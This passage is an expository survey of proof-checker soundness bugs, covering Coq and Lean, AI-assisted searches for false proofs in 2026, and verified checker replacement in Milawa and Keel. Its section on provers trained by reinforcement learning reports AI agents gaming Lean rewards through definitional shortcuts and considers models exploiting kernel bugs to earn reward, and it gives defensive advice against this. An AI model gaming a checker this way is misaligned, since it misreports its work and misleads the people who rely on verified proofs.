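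Mizar, another proof assistant with a large mathematics library, has also had a few soundness bugs, including one in version 6.3 in 2003. Only members of its user association could read the source code, which Adams thought made undiscovered problems more likely.

### Whether LCF systems have a better record

Paulson says that LCF systems have the better record, and the distribution of Coq's bugs partly supports him. Conversion machines and universes account for 26 of the 49 fixed bugs. The kernels of Isabelle and HOL Light have no universes, no guard checker and nothing like Coq's fast evaluators, so they can't have most of these bugs.

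However, that is mainly an argument for simple logics. Lean 3 had a type theory and stored proof objects, but Carneiro knew of no reported soundness bug in its kernel. Paulson himself once wrote that users of LCF systems found a serious bug every year or so, about the rate that Monniaux and Boulmé give for Coq. The comparison also depends on which systems count as LCF. Adams includes Coq, because OCaml's type system protects Coq's kernel from the rest of the program.

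The counts may also depend more on the people looking for bugs than on the kernels. Suppose two kernels each contain 20 soundness bugs. If the first kernel's many users find and publish 16 of them, and the second's few users find and publish two, the second kernel will look eight times safer.

Coq's list shows signs of this. Only six of the 49 fixes date from before 2014, and the other 43 came in the following 11 years. New features explain part of the increase, but many of the bugs fixed after 2013 were much older. Four people, Gilbert, Pédrot, Dénès and Guillaume Melquiond, found or helped to find 31 of the 49. If they had worked on something else, the list would probably be much shorter and the kernel less safe.

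The record has become more complete. The copy that came with Coq 8.16.1 was still labeled a "preliminary compilation" and had 516 lines, compared with 811 in version 8.20.

Projects also disagree about what counts as a soundness bug. Coq's developers include faults that require a specially written plugin or a forged file. One thread in Lean's Zulip Chat Archive describes how a program can add a bogus theorem without sending it to the kernel, but its author treats this as a known limitation that an external checker would detect. Under Coq's convention, Lean's count would be higher.

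Records of soundness bugs are good evidence of which features are dangerous, but they are a poor basis for ranking proof assistants. Coq's list is long partly because its kernel is complicated and partly because its developers are willing to look for bugs and publish them.

### The bugs nobody has found yet

A bug list can't show how many bugs remain, but Coq's history gives an idea of how large that number can be. By the end of 2013, the developers had fixed six of the bugs now on Coq's list. Judging by the version numbers they later recorded, at least 12 others were already in released versions and had not yet been fixed.

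The number of bugs is also a poor measure of how often they affect honest work. The most disruptive entry is probably a multiplication error in Coq 8.10.0 to 8.10.2, which made calculations with one of its large-number libraries wrong on 32-bit computers. Anyone doing such a calculation there could have run into it, but the developers considered it "unrealistic" that anyone would trigger a certain older bug by chance.

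They gave similar assessments, such as "low" risk or "unlikely", for 14 of the 49 fixed bugs. These assessments are reasonable for users who make honest mistakes. Monniaux and Boulmé reason the same way when they argue that CompCert's developers are unlikely to have exploited a Coq bug by accident without anyone noticing.

Like Harrison's argument from coincidence, this reasoning doesn't cover deliberate deception. Adams advised auditors to assume malicious intent, and vandalism isn't the only possible motive. Flyspeck split its main argument into about 700 lemmas and paid a cash bounty for the proof of each, so a contributor who knew of a flaw in HOL Light would have had a financial reason to exploit it.

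## AI systems searching for false proofs in 2026

For decades, people had to work out proofs of `False` by hand. In 2026 they began using AI systems, which can read a kernel's source code, write a candidate proof, run it, and try again after each rejection.

### Stérin's test

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, look for proofs of `False` in Rocq and in three checkers for Lean. The search took about 72 hours of computing time, and experts gave the model hints. The model found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel.

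The ten successes are solid evidence, because anyone can run a proof of `False` and see whether the checker accepts it. Seven is a large number for Rocq, whose developers' list of critical bugs averages a little over two a year. If each proof used a separate bug, the model found about three years' worth.

The model didn't get equal hints for each system, so the scores don't reliably rank the kernels, even though Lean's official kernel is at the top and Rocq at the bottom. Suppose two kernels each have 20,000 lines and ten faults. For one of them, an expert directs the model to a 2,000-line component that contains five of the faults. With the same computing time, the model can examine each of those lines ten times as closely. It might find four faults there and only one in the other kernel, although the two kernels are equally bad.

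Rocq's public bug list and its stored exploits may have helped the model too.

The differences between the Lean checkers are too small to mean much, even without the hints. If a search finds one fault per checker on average, it will find none in a given checker about 37% of the time and two or more about 26% of the time.

### The bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Lean's main protection against a bug in one kernel is that other kernels can check the same proof. De Moura argued in March 2026 that an exploit would have to defeat every kernel at once. Slides for a June talk (Lean, 2026) added that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Comparing kernels exposes a bug only if they disagree, and in July two of them accepted the same false proof.

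On 25 July Ramana Kumar, one of the researchers behind the verified HOL Light kernel and Candle, published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof had no gaps marked `sorry`, and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

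The official kernel was missing a check in its code for nested inductive types, and the fault involved phantom parameters. A phantom parameter is part of a type's name but doesn't appear in the data the type stores. For example, a programmer might define `Length metres` and `Length feet` as different types, although each stores only a number. The unit is the phantom parameter.

The temporary definition that the kernel builds for a nested type omitted phantom parameters, so the kernel never type-checked the arguments the user supplied for them. The repaired kernel checks those arguments.

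nanoda did check those arguments, but it did not verify the name of the structure's type in a projection, the compact expression for one field of a structure. Jeremy Chen had reported this fault, which was unrelated to the one in Lean, and nanoda had a fix about a week before anyone reported the Lean fault.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's long development to a small proof of `False` and reported it. The reduction removed the number theory and left only the part the kernel had wrongly accepted, which showed the developers where the fault was. They proposed a fix an hour later. Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day.

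In Lean's release note for that version (2026), the developers warned that the bug worked even against comparator, their recommended tool for untrusted proofs. They explained that a second checker had given less protection than expected because an attacker could write one proof that exploited both this bug and an unrelated bug in the other checker. The official kernel ignored part of the file, so the attacker could fill that part with whatever the other checker would accept.

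In a postmortem dated 1 August, de Moura argued that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs. He added that people who rely on it need current versions of both. This was true on the day Kumar published, when an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. But the official kernel had not yet been fixed, so only nanoda's fix from a few days earlier protected users. Two weeks before Kumar published, no available version of either checker would have rejected the proof. lean4lean would not have helped, because it copies the official kernel's treatment of inductive types.

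The March argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. An attacker must get past every checker in use, but one file can contain a separate trick for each, and AI makes the tricks easier to find.

Kumar believed it was a coincidence that his proof matched a recently reported nanoda bug, but he couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available. If the model had seen the report, anyone slow to update is at particular risk, because attackers can use public bug reports to work out which older versions to target.

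Kumar used the disproof to help launch his company, which uses Candle, according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a September 2026 post by two practitioners who call themselves Max and Thomas. He wasn't trying to fool anyone for long. Max adds that everyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell it was cheating. Kumar's proof had to send its definition straight to the kernel because an earlier stage of Lean rejects the same definition when it is written as ordinary Lean source.

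### Eight soundness fixes in eight weeks

Kumar's bug was the second of the month. The first was a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.32.1, released on 22 July. While the kernel checks a function, it uses placeholders for the inputs, just as it treated `h` as an arbitrary proof when it checked `and_flip`. A finished definition must not contain any of these placeholders. The kernel enforced this rule for ordinary definitions and theorems but not for opaque definitions, whose contents it never unfolds.

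An attacker could exploit this only by running code in the same process as the kernel. Lean's developers pointed out in the 4.32.1 release note (2026) that such code already had more direct ways to get a false theorem accepted, and that comparator was not affected.

More fixes followed in August and September. The table lists the eight that fixed what the developers described as soundness bugs or ways to prove `False`. The last column shows what would have stopped a bogus proof before each fix.

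| Release | What was wrong | Who reported or found it | What would have stopped a bogus proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | No check for leftover placeholders in opaque definitions | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | No type check on phantom parameters of nested types | Kumar, with AI assistance; reported by Gopinathan | A current nanoda |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | The kernel failed to recognise some universe levels that may turn out to be the level of propositions | Not named | nanoda |
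| 4.33.0 | User-chosen names could clash with the kernel's own names for nested types | Not named | Comparator |
| 4.33.0 | A fault in the module system | Not named | Comparator |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | Equality answers depended on earlier questions | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | nanoda |
| 4.34.0 | A test for propositions gave an answer when it should have rejected the term | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
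| 4.34.0 | A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Any checker not built on that runtime |

The August entries come from Lean's release note for 4.33.0 (2026), where the developers also describe a ninth change as a possible soundness issue. Comparator would have stopped three of the eight faults. Catching four more would have required a second checker such as nanoda, and in one case nanoda also accepted a false proof.

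The three September faults show how differently a kernel can fail.

Lean's kernel can fail to confirm that a equals c even after confirming that a equals b and that b equals c. This is safe on its own. To save time, though, the kernel also kept an equality cache, which grouped terms it had already found equal. Once a, b and c were in one group, the kernel reported a and c as equal without comparing them, so its result depended on which comparisons it had made earlier.

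Other parts of the kernel relied on the same question always getting the same answer, so a specially built file could exploit inconsistent answers to prove `False`. An OpenAI agent produced two different exploits, and nanoda rejects both. The new kernel stores only the pairs it has compared.

Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must not let users extract data from a proof. If two equal proofs could yield the numbers 0 and 1, then 0 would equal 1. Before allowing a projection, the kernel checks whether the value is a proof. In some cases it could not determine this and treated the value as if it were not a proof, so the restriction did not apply. The kernel now rejects the term in those cases.

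nanoda also accepted the bogus proof that used this fault. It is stronger evidence against relying on two checkers than the Collatz case, because updating both programs would not have helped. Lean's release note for 4.34.0 (2026) mentions only one fault here, so the two checkers probably made the same mistake. The developers believe that lean4lean doesn't have it. A translation of the official kernel would normally be the least useful second opinion, but here it was apparently better than the independently written one.

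Lean's runtime keeps a reference count for each object, which tracks how many places in a program use it, and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. It stored this count in 32 bits. A file could push the count past its maximum and make it wrap around, and the runtime could then free an object that the kernel was still using. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use this to prove `False`. The runtime now freezes the count when it overflows and never frees that object.

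Carneiro's overflow bug also depended on a stored number that was too small for an extremely large input. Checking the kernel's rules one by one wouldn't have revealed the reference-counter fault, because the rules were correct.

AI reviewers also found faults outside the kernel. Trail of Bits was testing a new method of code review with GPT-5.6 when it found the native-evaluation bug that allowed its bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

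### Whether the faults are running out

Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in July, three in August and three in September. The lack of a decline doesn't show that Lean is getting worse, since AI systems had joined the search for bugs.

A better estimate of the number of faults would come from two searches of the same version. Suppose each search finds ten faults, with five in common. The second search has then found half of the first search's faults. If the searches are independent, it has probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total near 20. Searches of that kind would have little left to find if all ten faults were the same, but a very large number could remain if none were.

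Lean's 2026 reports can't provide this estimate because the developers repair each fault quickly, so a later search of the new version can't find it again. Only the nanoda fault is known to have been found twice, once by Chen and once in Kumar's AI-assisted proof, and the overlap means little if the model had read Chen's report. Developers could get much better information by keeping one old version unchanged and giving several teams the same computing budget to attack it.

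The repairs after July also went beyond the reported bugs. In 2024 Adjedj had warned that Lean's kernel never type-checked the recursors it derived for inductive types. Version 4.34.0 checks them and verifies that each of their computation rules produces a result of the right type. The developers now require version 6.3.0 or later of the GMP arithmetic library, because bugs in earlier versions can make Lean unsound in rare cases. Such changes can remove a whole class of faults, including ones nobody has found, but they add code to the kernel.

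### What an unsuccessful search shows

*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains why a successful search settles a question that an unsuccessful one can't. To apply the argument to proof checkers, let R(a, w) mean that checker a accepts file w as a proof of `False`. Anyone can test R(a, w) by running a on w.

- "Checker a has an exploit" means that there is some w for which R(a, w) holds. A statement of this form is called Σ₁, and a single exploit proves it.
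- "Checker a has no exploit" means that R(a, w) fails for every w. A statement of this form is called Π₁, and no finite number of failed attempts proves it.

Even with a better AI system, failing to find an exploit doesn't prove that none exists. Suppose a search tries a limited number of inputs on any program it receives and reports "no exploit" if they all fail. Kang and Kim prove that if no procedure can decide for every program whether it has an exploit, such a search gives the wrong answer for infinitely many programs, however well the AI system chooses its inputs. If the search were wrong for only finitely many programs, correcting those answers would give a procedure that decides the question for every program, contradicting the assumption.

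The theorem concerns all programs together, so it doesn't rule out a proof that one particular kernel is safe. Kang and Kim define assurance as all-or-nothing and consider such a proof the only way to get it. This standard is too strict for most purposes. A failed search for a false proof is also evidence of safety, though weaker, and its weight depends on how likely the search was to find a false proof if one existed.

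Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a kernel has an exploitable fault, and then a search finds nothing. If the search would find an existing fault 60% of the time, your estimate should fall to about 29%. If it would find one only 10% of the time, your estimate should fall only to about 47%.

Stérin's test shows how hard it is to know which of these cases applies. His search found nothing in Lean's official kernel in March, but four months later Kumar had a proof of a false theorem. The code for nested types had been in Lean 4 for years, so the fault was almost certainly there in March and the model missed it.

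A research team could estimate how likely a search is to find a bug by secretly putting known faults back into a copy of the kernel and counting how many the AI system finds. The model may have read about old bugs in training, so the team would also need to invent new ones. A report that the model found eight of ten planted faults and nothing else would be much more informative than a report that it found nothing.

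### Provers that learn from the checker's answers

AI companies train models to write proofs partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. If the reward depends on whether Lean accepts a proof, a false proof that Lean accepts earns as much as a real one.

Someone who writes a wrong proof by mistake would hit a kernel fault only by chance. Suppose one mistaken proof in a billion does so. If users make a million mistakes in total, the chance that any of these proofs hits the fault is about one in a thousand, and such an accident is unlikely to happen twice. A model in training could make billions of attempts, and after one success it becomes more likely to try the same trick again.

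A model is under the most pressure to trick the proof checker when a statement is false, because no valid proof exists and only a trick can earn the reward. Training sets contain faulty statements because models often translate ordinary mathematics into Lean incorrectly. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that for one 2025 benchmark, an automatic filter that checked whether the meaning was preserved rejected most of the translations that Lean accepted, and human experts then found further errors.

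The same survey reports that in one group of AI agents, Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks without a real proof because of a shortcut in a definition. The definition let the agents easily satisfy the wording of the task without needing a kernel bug. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that before version 4.20.0, Lean's `apply?` tactic could also report success without the usual warning about gaps, even though no theorem had passed the ordinary kernel check. The paper advises anyone training a prover to use a repaired version of Lean, inspect the axioms, and reward only proofs that pass the strictest available check.

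That advice blocks the easy tricks. A model still looking for one would then have more reason to attack the kernel, so the strictest check should include several checkers. Ideally, at least one should play no part in training, because a model can't learn to exploit a program whose answers never affected its reward. Something close to this happened after OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations in September. De Moura told Superinteressante, in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, that the proof passed when community members checked its hundreds of thousands of lines with verifiers they had built themselves.

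Reward-trained models may already have found kernel bugs on their own. Max wonders whether OpenAI found all the soundness bugs it reported by looking for them, or found some because models cheated in training. Lean's developers credit "AI adversarial testing" with finding the three September faults, which suggests a deliberate search for those three.

Max has bet Thomas $256 that, within a year of their September post, someone will publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator. To win, he also needs at least two experienced Lean programmers to discuss the proof on Lean's public forum and take at least 48 hours to discover the flaw. The flaw could be a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean.

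Max expects this because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms professionally, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but he thinks experts would notice. They can safely load the exported proof and examine it with as many tools as they like, and at least one tool will usually reveal a trick that fools the kernel. He worries more about an exploit hidden in a very large proof, since a model can easily produce 100 million lines.

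The Collatz case only partly supports Thomas. A disproof of a famous conjecture that most people believe makes every reader look for the trick, but a bogus proof of something mathematicians expect to be true would attract less suspicion. Thomas also suggests a check that doesn't depend on suspicion. A program could write every definition in a finished proof back out as ordinary Lean source, run Lean on it, and list the definitions that fail, which would have included Kumar's.

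## How one checker is replaced by another

Everyone who installed one of Lean's 2026 repairs replaced one kernel with another. The bugs were a good reason to give up the old kernel, but they were no reason to trust the new one. Suppose you trust a checker A, and someone offers you a checker B that is faster or accepts shorter proofs. You could accept B on any of three grounds:

- Re-checking: whenever B accepts a statement, it also writes out a proof that A can check.
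- A fidelity theorem: A checks one proof, once, that every statement B will ever accept has an A proof.
- A stronger logic: B can prove statements that A can't, and you accept the extra assumptions that make B's logic sound.

### One arithmetic rule, three ways

A's numbers are built from 0 and the successor S, as in Lean, and two equations define addition:

```
n + 0    = n
n + S(m) = S(n + m)
```

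A accepts a sum only if the proof applies these equations one step at a time. The proof of 2 + 3 = 5 takes four steps:

```
2 + 3 = S(2 + 2)
      = S(S(2 + 1))
      = S(S(S(2 + 0)))
      = S(S(S(2)))
```

The last expression is 5. Adding a million this way takes 1,000,001 steps. B has all of A's rules and one more, which checks a + b = c by adding a and b with the processor's arithmetic and accepting if the answer is c.

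**Re-checking.** B adds 2 and 3, gets 5, and writes out the four steps above for A to check. If B miscalculated and claimed that 2 + 3 = 6, it could not write a valid proof, and A would reject whatever it wrote. Nobody has to prove anything about B. But A still has to work through a million and one steps whenever someone adds a million, so B saves people effort but doesn't reduce the checking A has to do.

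The fidelity theorem for the new rule is "for all a, b and c, if B's calculation gives a + b = c, then A has a proof of a + b = c." The proof is by induction on b. If b is 0, the first equation is the whole proof. If A has a proof that a + b = d, one more step with the second equation gives a proof that a + S(b) = S(d). Someone also has to prove that the processor's method of adding binary digits gives the same answer as counting up one at a time. After A has checked all this once, B can add a million in one step. The theorem guarantees that the long proof exists, so nobody has to write it out.

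When B accepts a large sum, one can use the fidelity theorem to prove in A that the equation has a proof in A. To derive the equation itself, A would also need a reflection principle, "if A proves it, then it is true". By Löb's theorem, A can prove this principle only for statements it can already prove. The user therefore takes the last step outside A's logic, by deciding to accept B's answer from now on.

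To make that decision, the user has to believe A when it proves that a proof exists. A's consistency doesn't guarantee that the proof does exist. For example, ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" is consistent if ZFC is, but it proves that ZFC can derive a contradiction, and therefore that it can itself prove every statement. It would certify any replacement as faithful, even a program that accepts every file. People who use A normally believe much more about it than consistency, so this assumption adds little. If they are right, B accepts only statements that A could have proved.

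Addition never needs a stronger logic, but a small extension of B's rule does. Let `test(n)` be a program that returns 0 if the number n encodes a proof of `False` in A, and 1 otherwise. If A is consistent, `test(n)` always returns 1, so an engineer gives B a shortcut that replaces `test(n)` with 1 without running the program.

If the shortcut applies only to particular numbers, A can prove that it is faithful, because an A proof of `test(n) = 1` exists for any given n. If n doesn't encode a proof of `False`, running the program gives an A proof of `test(n) = 1`. If n does encode one, A proves every statement, including `test(n) = 1`.

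If the shortcut also applies when n is a variable, B can prove "`test(n) = 1` for every n". That statement amounts to the consistency of A, so by Gödel's theorem a consistent A can't prove it, and the shortcut is not faithful. A can prove "for every n, A proves `test(n) = 1`", but it can't infer "`test(n) = 1` for every n" from that. Anyone who installs this version of B has to assume the consistency of A, or something that implies it. Harrison's axiom about large sets and the cardinals in Fallenstein and Kumar's work are assumptions of this kind.

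| | Re-checking | Fidelity theorem | Stronger logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before the change | Write code that produces A proofs | Prove one theorem about all of B's answers | Prove B sound from the new assumption |
| Steps to check a + b | b + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Statements B can prove | Same as A | Same as A | More than A |
| What the user trusts | A | A, including its claims about which proofs exist, and that the running program is the one in the theorem | The new assumption as well |
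| Reflection principle | Not needed | Applied outside A, when the user switches to B | Proved in the stronger logic |

Re-checking is the best choice for a rule that people seldom use. A fidelity theorem takes a lot of work to prove, but that work doesn't grow with the number of proofs B later checks. A stronger logic is worth its extra assumption only if people want theorems that A cannot prove, or want a proof of A's soundness.

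A fidelity theorem gives no guarantee that B still accepts people's old proofs, so users need separate evidence of that.

### Milawa's eleven levels

The most complete example of replacement by fidelity theorem is Milawa, which Jared Davis built for his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin. It is a simplified version of ACL2, a theorem prover that engineers use to verify hardware. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis 2009) starts from a checker called Level 1, which accepts only the most basic rules of a simple logic. People have to establish by reading that Level 1 is correct and its logic is sound.

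Davis wrote Level 1 as a function in Milawa's own logic, and the same text runs as a Lisp program. Level 1 therefore both checks proofs and defines what "provable" means, so Milawa can prove theorems about provability.

Milawa has a SWITCH command that takes the name of a new checking function. The command searches the theorems Milawa has already accepted for the new function's fidelity claim, which is that whenever the function accepts a proof of φ, some Level 1 proof of φ exists. If the claim is there, Milawa uses the new function to check every later proof. Otherwise it reports an error.

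Davis wanted his final checker to accept a whole automated proof strategy as one step. Proving that checker faithful in Level 1's tiny steps would have required a proof too large for his computers, so he added nine intermediate checkers. The table gives the size of the proofs that justify each level, in billions of Lisp pairs, the basic unit of storage in Lisp.

| Level | What it adds | Size of the proofs (billions of pairs) | Checker for those proofs |
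|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Simple rules for "and", "or" and "not" | 18.4 | Level 1 |
| 3 | Rules about equality and "if" | 8.0 | Level 2 |
| 4 | Groundwork for the later levels | 19.1 | Level 3 |
| 5 | Chains of equivalences | 9.3 | Level 4 |
| 6 | The main algorithm for splitting a goal into cases | 3.3 | Level 5 |
| 7 | Complete case splitting in one step | 0.9 | Level 6 |
| 8 | Records of rewriting, including evaluation | 6.8 | Level 7 |
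| 9 | Rewriting with unconditional rules | 1.5 | Level 8 |
| 10 | Rewriting with conditional rules | 60.6 | Level 9 |
| 11 | Whole proof strategies | 2.7 | Level 10 |

A typical Level 2 rule turns "(A or B) or C" into "A or (B or C)", which takes eight steps at Level 1. The Level 2 checker only compares the shapes of the two formulas. To prove the rule faithful, Davis showed that if the first formula has a Level 1 proof, then adding those eight steps produces a Level 1 proof of the second. Another Level 2 rule replaces 126 Level 1 steps.

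Every fidelity claim refers to Level 1, not to the level just below. For example, a Level 2 proof shows that Level 3 is faithful. Since Level 2 is faithful, a Level 1 proof of the same claim must also exist, though nobody has written it. The same argument works at each level, so the logic does not get weaker or need new axioms at higher levels.

### How Davis translated the proofs

Milawa has a rule much like B's arithmetic rule. Its evaluator reduces fact(5), the product of the numbers from 1 to 5, to 120 in one step. Davis proved the rule faithful as follows:

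1. He wrote a second version of the evaluator. Instead of returning 120, it constructs a complete Level 1 proof that fact(5) = 120.
2. He proved that, for all sensible inputs, the second version constructs a valid proof.
3. He proved that the conclusion of that proof always matches the first evaluator's answer.

Re-checking would require exactly the second version. With a fidelity theorem, someone still has to write the code that produces A proofs, but they prove that code correct instead of running it on every example.

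Davis did this for all of Milawa's methods. He first worked out the argument in ACL2, with about 2,700 definitions and 11,600 lemmas, and treated it only as a sketch. He then had Milawa find the proofs again with its full set of methods, which were not yet trusted. Finally, he used the proof-constructing versions of those methods to translate each result into steps that the level below could check. Proofs about Level 2 became Level 1 proofs, proofs about Level 3 became Level 2 proofs, and so on. An error in ACL2 or in the untrusted search could not cause an invalid proof to be accepted, because the checker at each level examined the translated proof.

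The theorem about the evaluator shows why the intermediate levels were necessary. When Davis tried to construct the proof at Level 1, the computer ran out of its 32 GB of memory after more than 25 billion pairs. At Level 2 the proof had 8.3 billion pairs and took almost nine hours to check. At Level 7, which Davis used for the final version, it had 222 million pairs and took about half an hour. Level 11 could have checked it in under three minutes.

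Davis tried the whole sequence on 18 combinations of computer and Lisp implementation to guard against faults in either. Eleven finished, taking from 19 hours to 13 days. The other seven crashed or ran out of memory. No combination rejected a proof.

Davis spent about two and a half years on the main programming and proving. Other projects had considered similar changes without going as far. Konrad Slind had proposed letting HOL accept a theorem once someone had proved that a full HOL proof could be constructed, but nobody had implemented this. Amine Chaieb and Tobias Nipkow verified a procedure for a simple form of arithmetic in Isabelle and added an experimental rule that accepts its answers without re-checking them, which was reportedly 200 times faster. They proved that the procedure preserves the meaning of formulas, whereas Davis proved that a Level 1 proof exists. Their approach avoids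 describing the kernel inside the logic, but Davis points out that it gives no way to reason about the kernel's own rules.

### From Level 1 to machine code

The fidelity theorems left three assumptions about Level 1 and the program around it unproved: that Milawa's logic is sound, that the program follows that logic, and that the Lisp system runs the program correctly. The last assumption matters particularly for SWITCH because the fidelity theorem is about a mathematical function, while the computer runs a Lisp program with the same name. If the two behave differently, the theorem is useless.

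In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Davis and Myreen (2015) replaced all three assumptions with proofs in HOL4. Myreen, who also worked on CakeML, had helped develop Jitawa, a Lisp system built to run Milawa. Jitawa consists of 8,200 lines of verified machine code and a 200-line unverified C program that allocates memory before the verified code starts. Milawa's kernel, which includes SWITCH, is 1,700 lines of Lisp.

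Their main theorem is that Milawa's kernel, running on Jitawa, never accepts a false statement, whichever checkers users install with SWITCH. The HOL4 proof covers the kernel and everything below it. Milawa itself checks each new level against its fidelity claim. Neither proof covers the user interface, which lets users skip proofs or add axioms. This is harmless because the verified kernel re-checks the finished files.

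This result also supplies the reflection principle that SWITCH relies on. Milawa cannot prove that all its theorems are true, but HOL4's logic is strong enough to prove it. It follows that if Milawa proves that a Level 1 proof exists, then it does exist. Davis and Myreen therefore combined two of the grounds, using fidelity theorems to move Milawa from level to level and a stronger logic to justify the mechanism that makes those moves. Anyone who relies on the combined result has to trust HOL4 and its model of the processor.

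### How working projects change their kernels

Lean has no counterpart to SWITCH, and its developers don't need a fidelity theorem to release a new kernel. Such a theorem would not have helped with most of the 2026 repairs. A repair that only adds a check is automatically faithful to the old kernel, since the new kernel accepts nothing that the old one rejected, but the old kernel accepted proofs of `False`. After a soundness bug, a new kernel has to be faithful to the intended rules, which someone must first write down.

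The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists 12 changes to the kernel's soundness and robustness. Six fixed known or possible soundness bugs, and two didn't address a known soundness problem. The other four were hardening, which means they made checks stricter even though no exploit was known.

Before people trust such a change, they can gather several kinds of evidence. None of it resembles a fidelity theorem.

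**Review.** Another developer reads the change, as Breitner did for the Collatz fix. This is the only one of these steps where someone can question whether a rule makes sense, but the reviewer can miss a check that nobody has thought of.

Regression tests run the new kernel on a collection of old exploits, all of which it should reject. Rocq's developers keep many of their exploits for this purpose, and the Lean Kernel Arena has 97 invalid proofs. These tests catch known bugs that return and bugs closely related to them.

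Re-checking a whole library tests whether the new kernel still accepts valid proofs, which a fidelity theorem does not guarantee. It also shows whether any theorem in the library depended on the bug. Lean's official kernel can re-check Mathlib in well under an hour. But a new kernel that accepts all of Mathlib could still accept a proof of `False`.

Some changes unrelated to soundness still make old proofs fail. Version 4.33.0 also changed how the kernel limits deeply nested calculations. The old limit depended on the computer's memory stack, so the same proof could pass on one machine and fail on another. The new limit is a fixed number that users can set, and some people have to raise it for proofs that used to pass.

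**Comparison with other checkers.** When the new kernel and nanoda disagree, someone has to work out which program is right, or whether both are.

The same release contains a case similar to the toy arithmetic rule. Lean previously had no logical definition of floating-point numbers, which computers use for approximate decimals. The Lean Language Reference describes a new definition that lets the kernel work out, for example, that 0.1 + 0.2 is not exactly 0.3. Compiled programs still use the old, fast arithmetic. The developers compared the definition with this arithmetic on cases from Berkeley TestFloat, an established test suite, but did not report a proof that the two always agree. The kernel doesn't depend on the two agreeing, but a proof that uses `native_decide` might, as the mismatch in Lean's string function showed.

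| Step | What a machine can settle | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Nothing | Whether the rule and the code look right |
| Regression tests | Whether the kernel rejects the stored exploits | Which exploits to store |
| Re-checking a library | Whether the kernel still accepts it | Whether to change the kernel or the failing proofs |
| Comparison | Whether two checkers disagree | Which one is right |
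| Proof about the new code | Whether the code follows the written rules | Whether those are the intended rules |
| Stronger logic | Whether it is sound if some assumption holds | Whether to believe the assumption |
| Release | In Milawa, whether the fidelity claim has a proof | In Lean, whether the evidence is good enough |

Only the rows about new code and a stronger logic involve formal proofs that cover every input. Tests and library checks are mechanical, but they cover only the files people run them on.

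Carneiro hopes to make formal proof a normal part of the process, and plans to use Lean4Lean to justify future changes to Lean's kernel and type theory. If a developer only makes the equality check faster, the rules stay the same, so it would be enough to prove that any two terms the new code accepts as equal are equal under those rules. If a developer adds a rule, someone would also have to extend the consistency proof to cover it. Lean4Lean does not yet have a finished specification for inductive types, where several of the 2026 bugs were, so the plan would not yet cover the changes that most need it.

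### Keel: new rules without a new proof of the checker

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) presents a different design that makes one kind of change routine. Its verified proof checker is built to run inside the Linux kernel, which is the core of the operating system and is unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel.

Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the operating system, for instance to filter network traffic. An automatic analysis must first establish that each program is safe, and it sometimes rejects safe ones. In one example, a program has 800 bytes of space. It writes u bytes and then writes at most 800 − u more, starting where it stopped, so the total can never exceed 800. But the analysis tracks the starting point and the length separately. Each can be as large as 800, so the analysis calculates that the program might reach byte 1,600.

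An earlier project, BCF, let users overcome such a rejection with a proof. An outside solver assumes the program reaches the suspicious instruction and breaks the safety rule, then derives a contradiction. A checker inside Linux verifies the derivation. The proof for the example above has 33 steps and fits in 852 bytes. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker, which was about 5,000 lines of unverified C. Some of its rules were wrong, and it accepted some steps without checking them. The researchers showed that an attacker could use a forged proof to get an unsafe program past a safety check.

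Keel accepts proofs in the same format, which has 50 rules. One of those rules, called REWRITE, replaces an expression with an equal one according to a table. Solvers use many such equalities, so developers are likely to want more of them. The table has 164 entries, and each consists of a left side, a right side, the types of the variables and sometimes a condition. Here are two of them, slightly simplified:

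```
x > y            ->  y < x
extract(n, 0, x) ->  x        if n >= size(x) - 1
```

The second concerns a number x stored as a fixed-length row of bits. `extract(n, 0, x)` returns the bits from position n down to position 0.

When a proof uses an entry, Keel checks the step with the same code whichever entry it is:

1. It looks up the entry and checks that the supplied expressions have the right types.
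2. It puts them in place of the variables and rejects the step if the result makes no sense, for example because it refers to a bit that doesn't exist.
3. It checks that the condition follows from earlier steps or is true by calculation.
4. It records that the left side equals the right side.

Cai and colleagues proved in Lean that if every entry in the table is sound, then every REWRITE step is sound. The theorem covers any table written in this format, so a developer can add an entry without changing the checker or its soundness proof.

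The developer must still prove the new entry. The proof must show that the two sides are equal for all values that meet the condition and for which both sides make sense. A script translates the entry into Lean and generates the statement to prove. For the `extract` entry and an 8-bit x, the condition requires n to be at least 7, and the left side makes sense only if n is less than 8. So n must be 7, and the left side takes all eight bits of x, which gives x.

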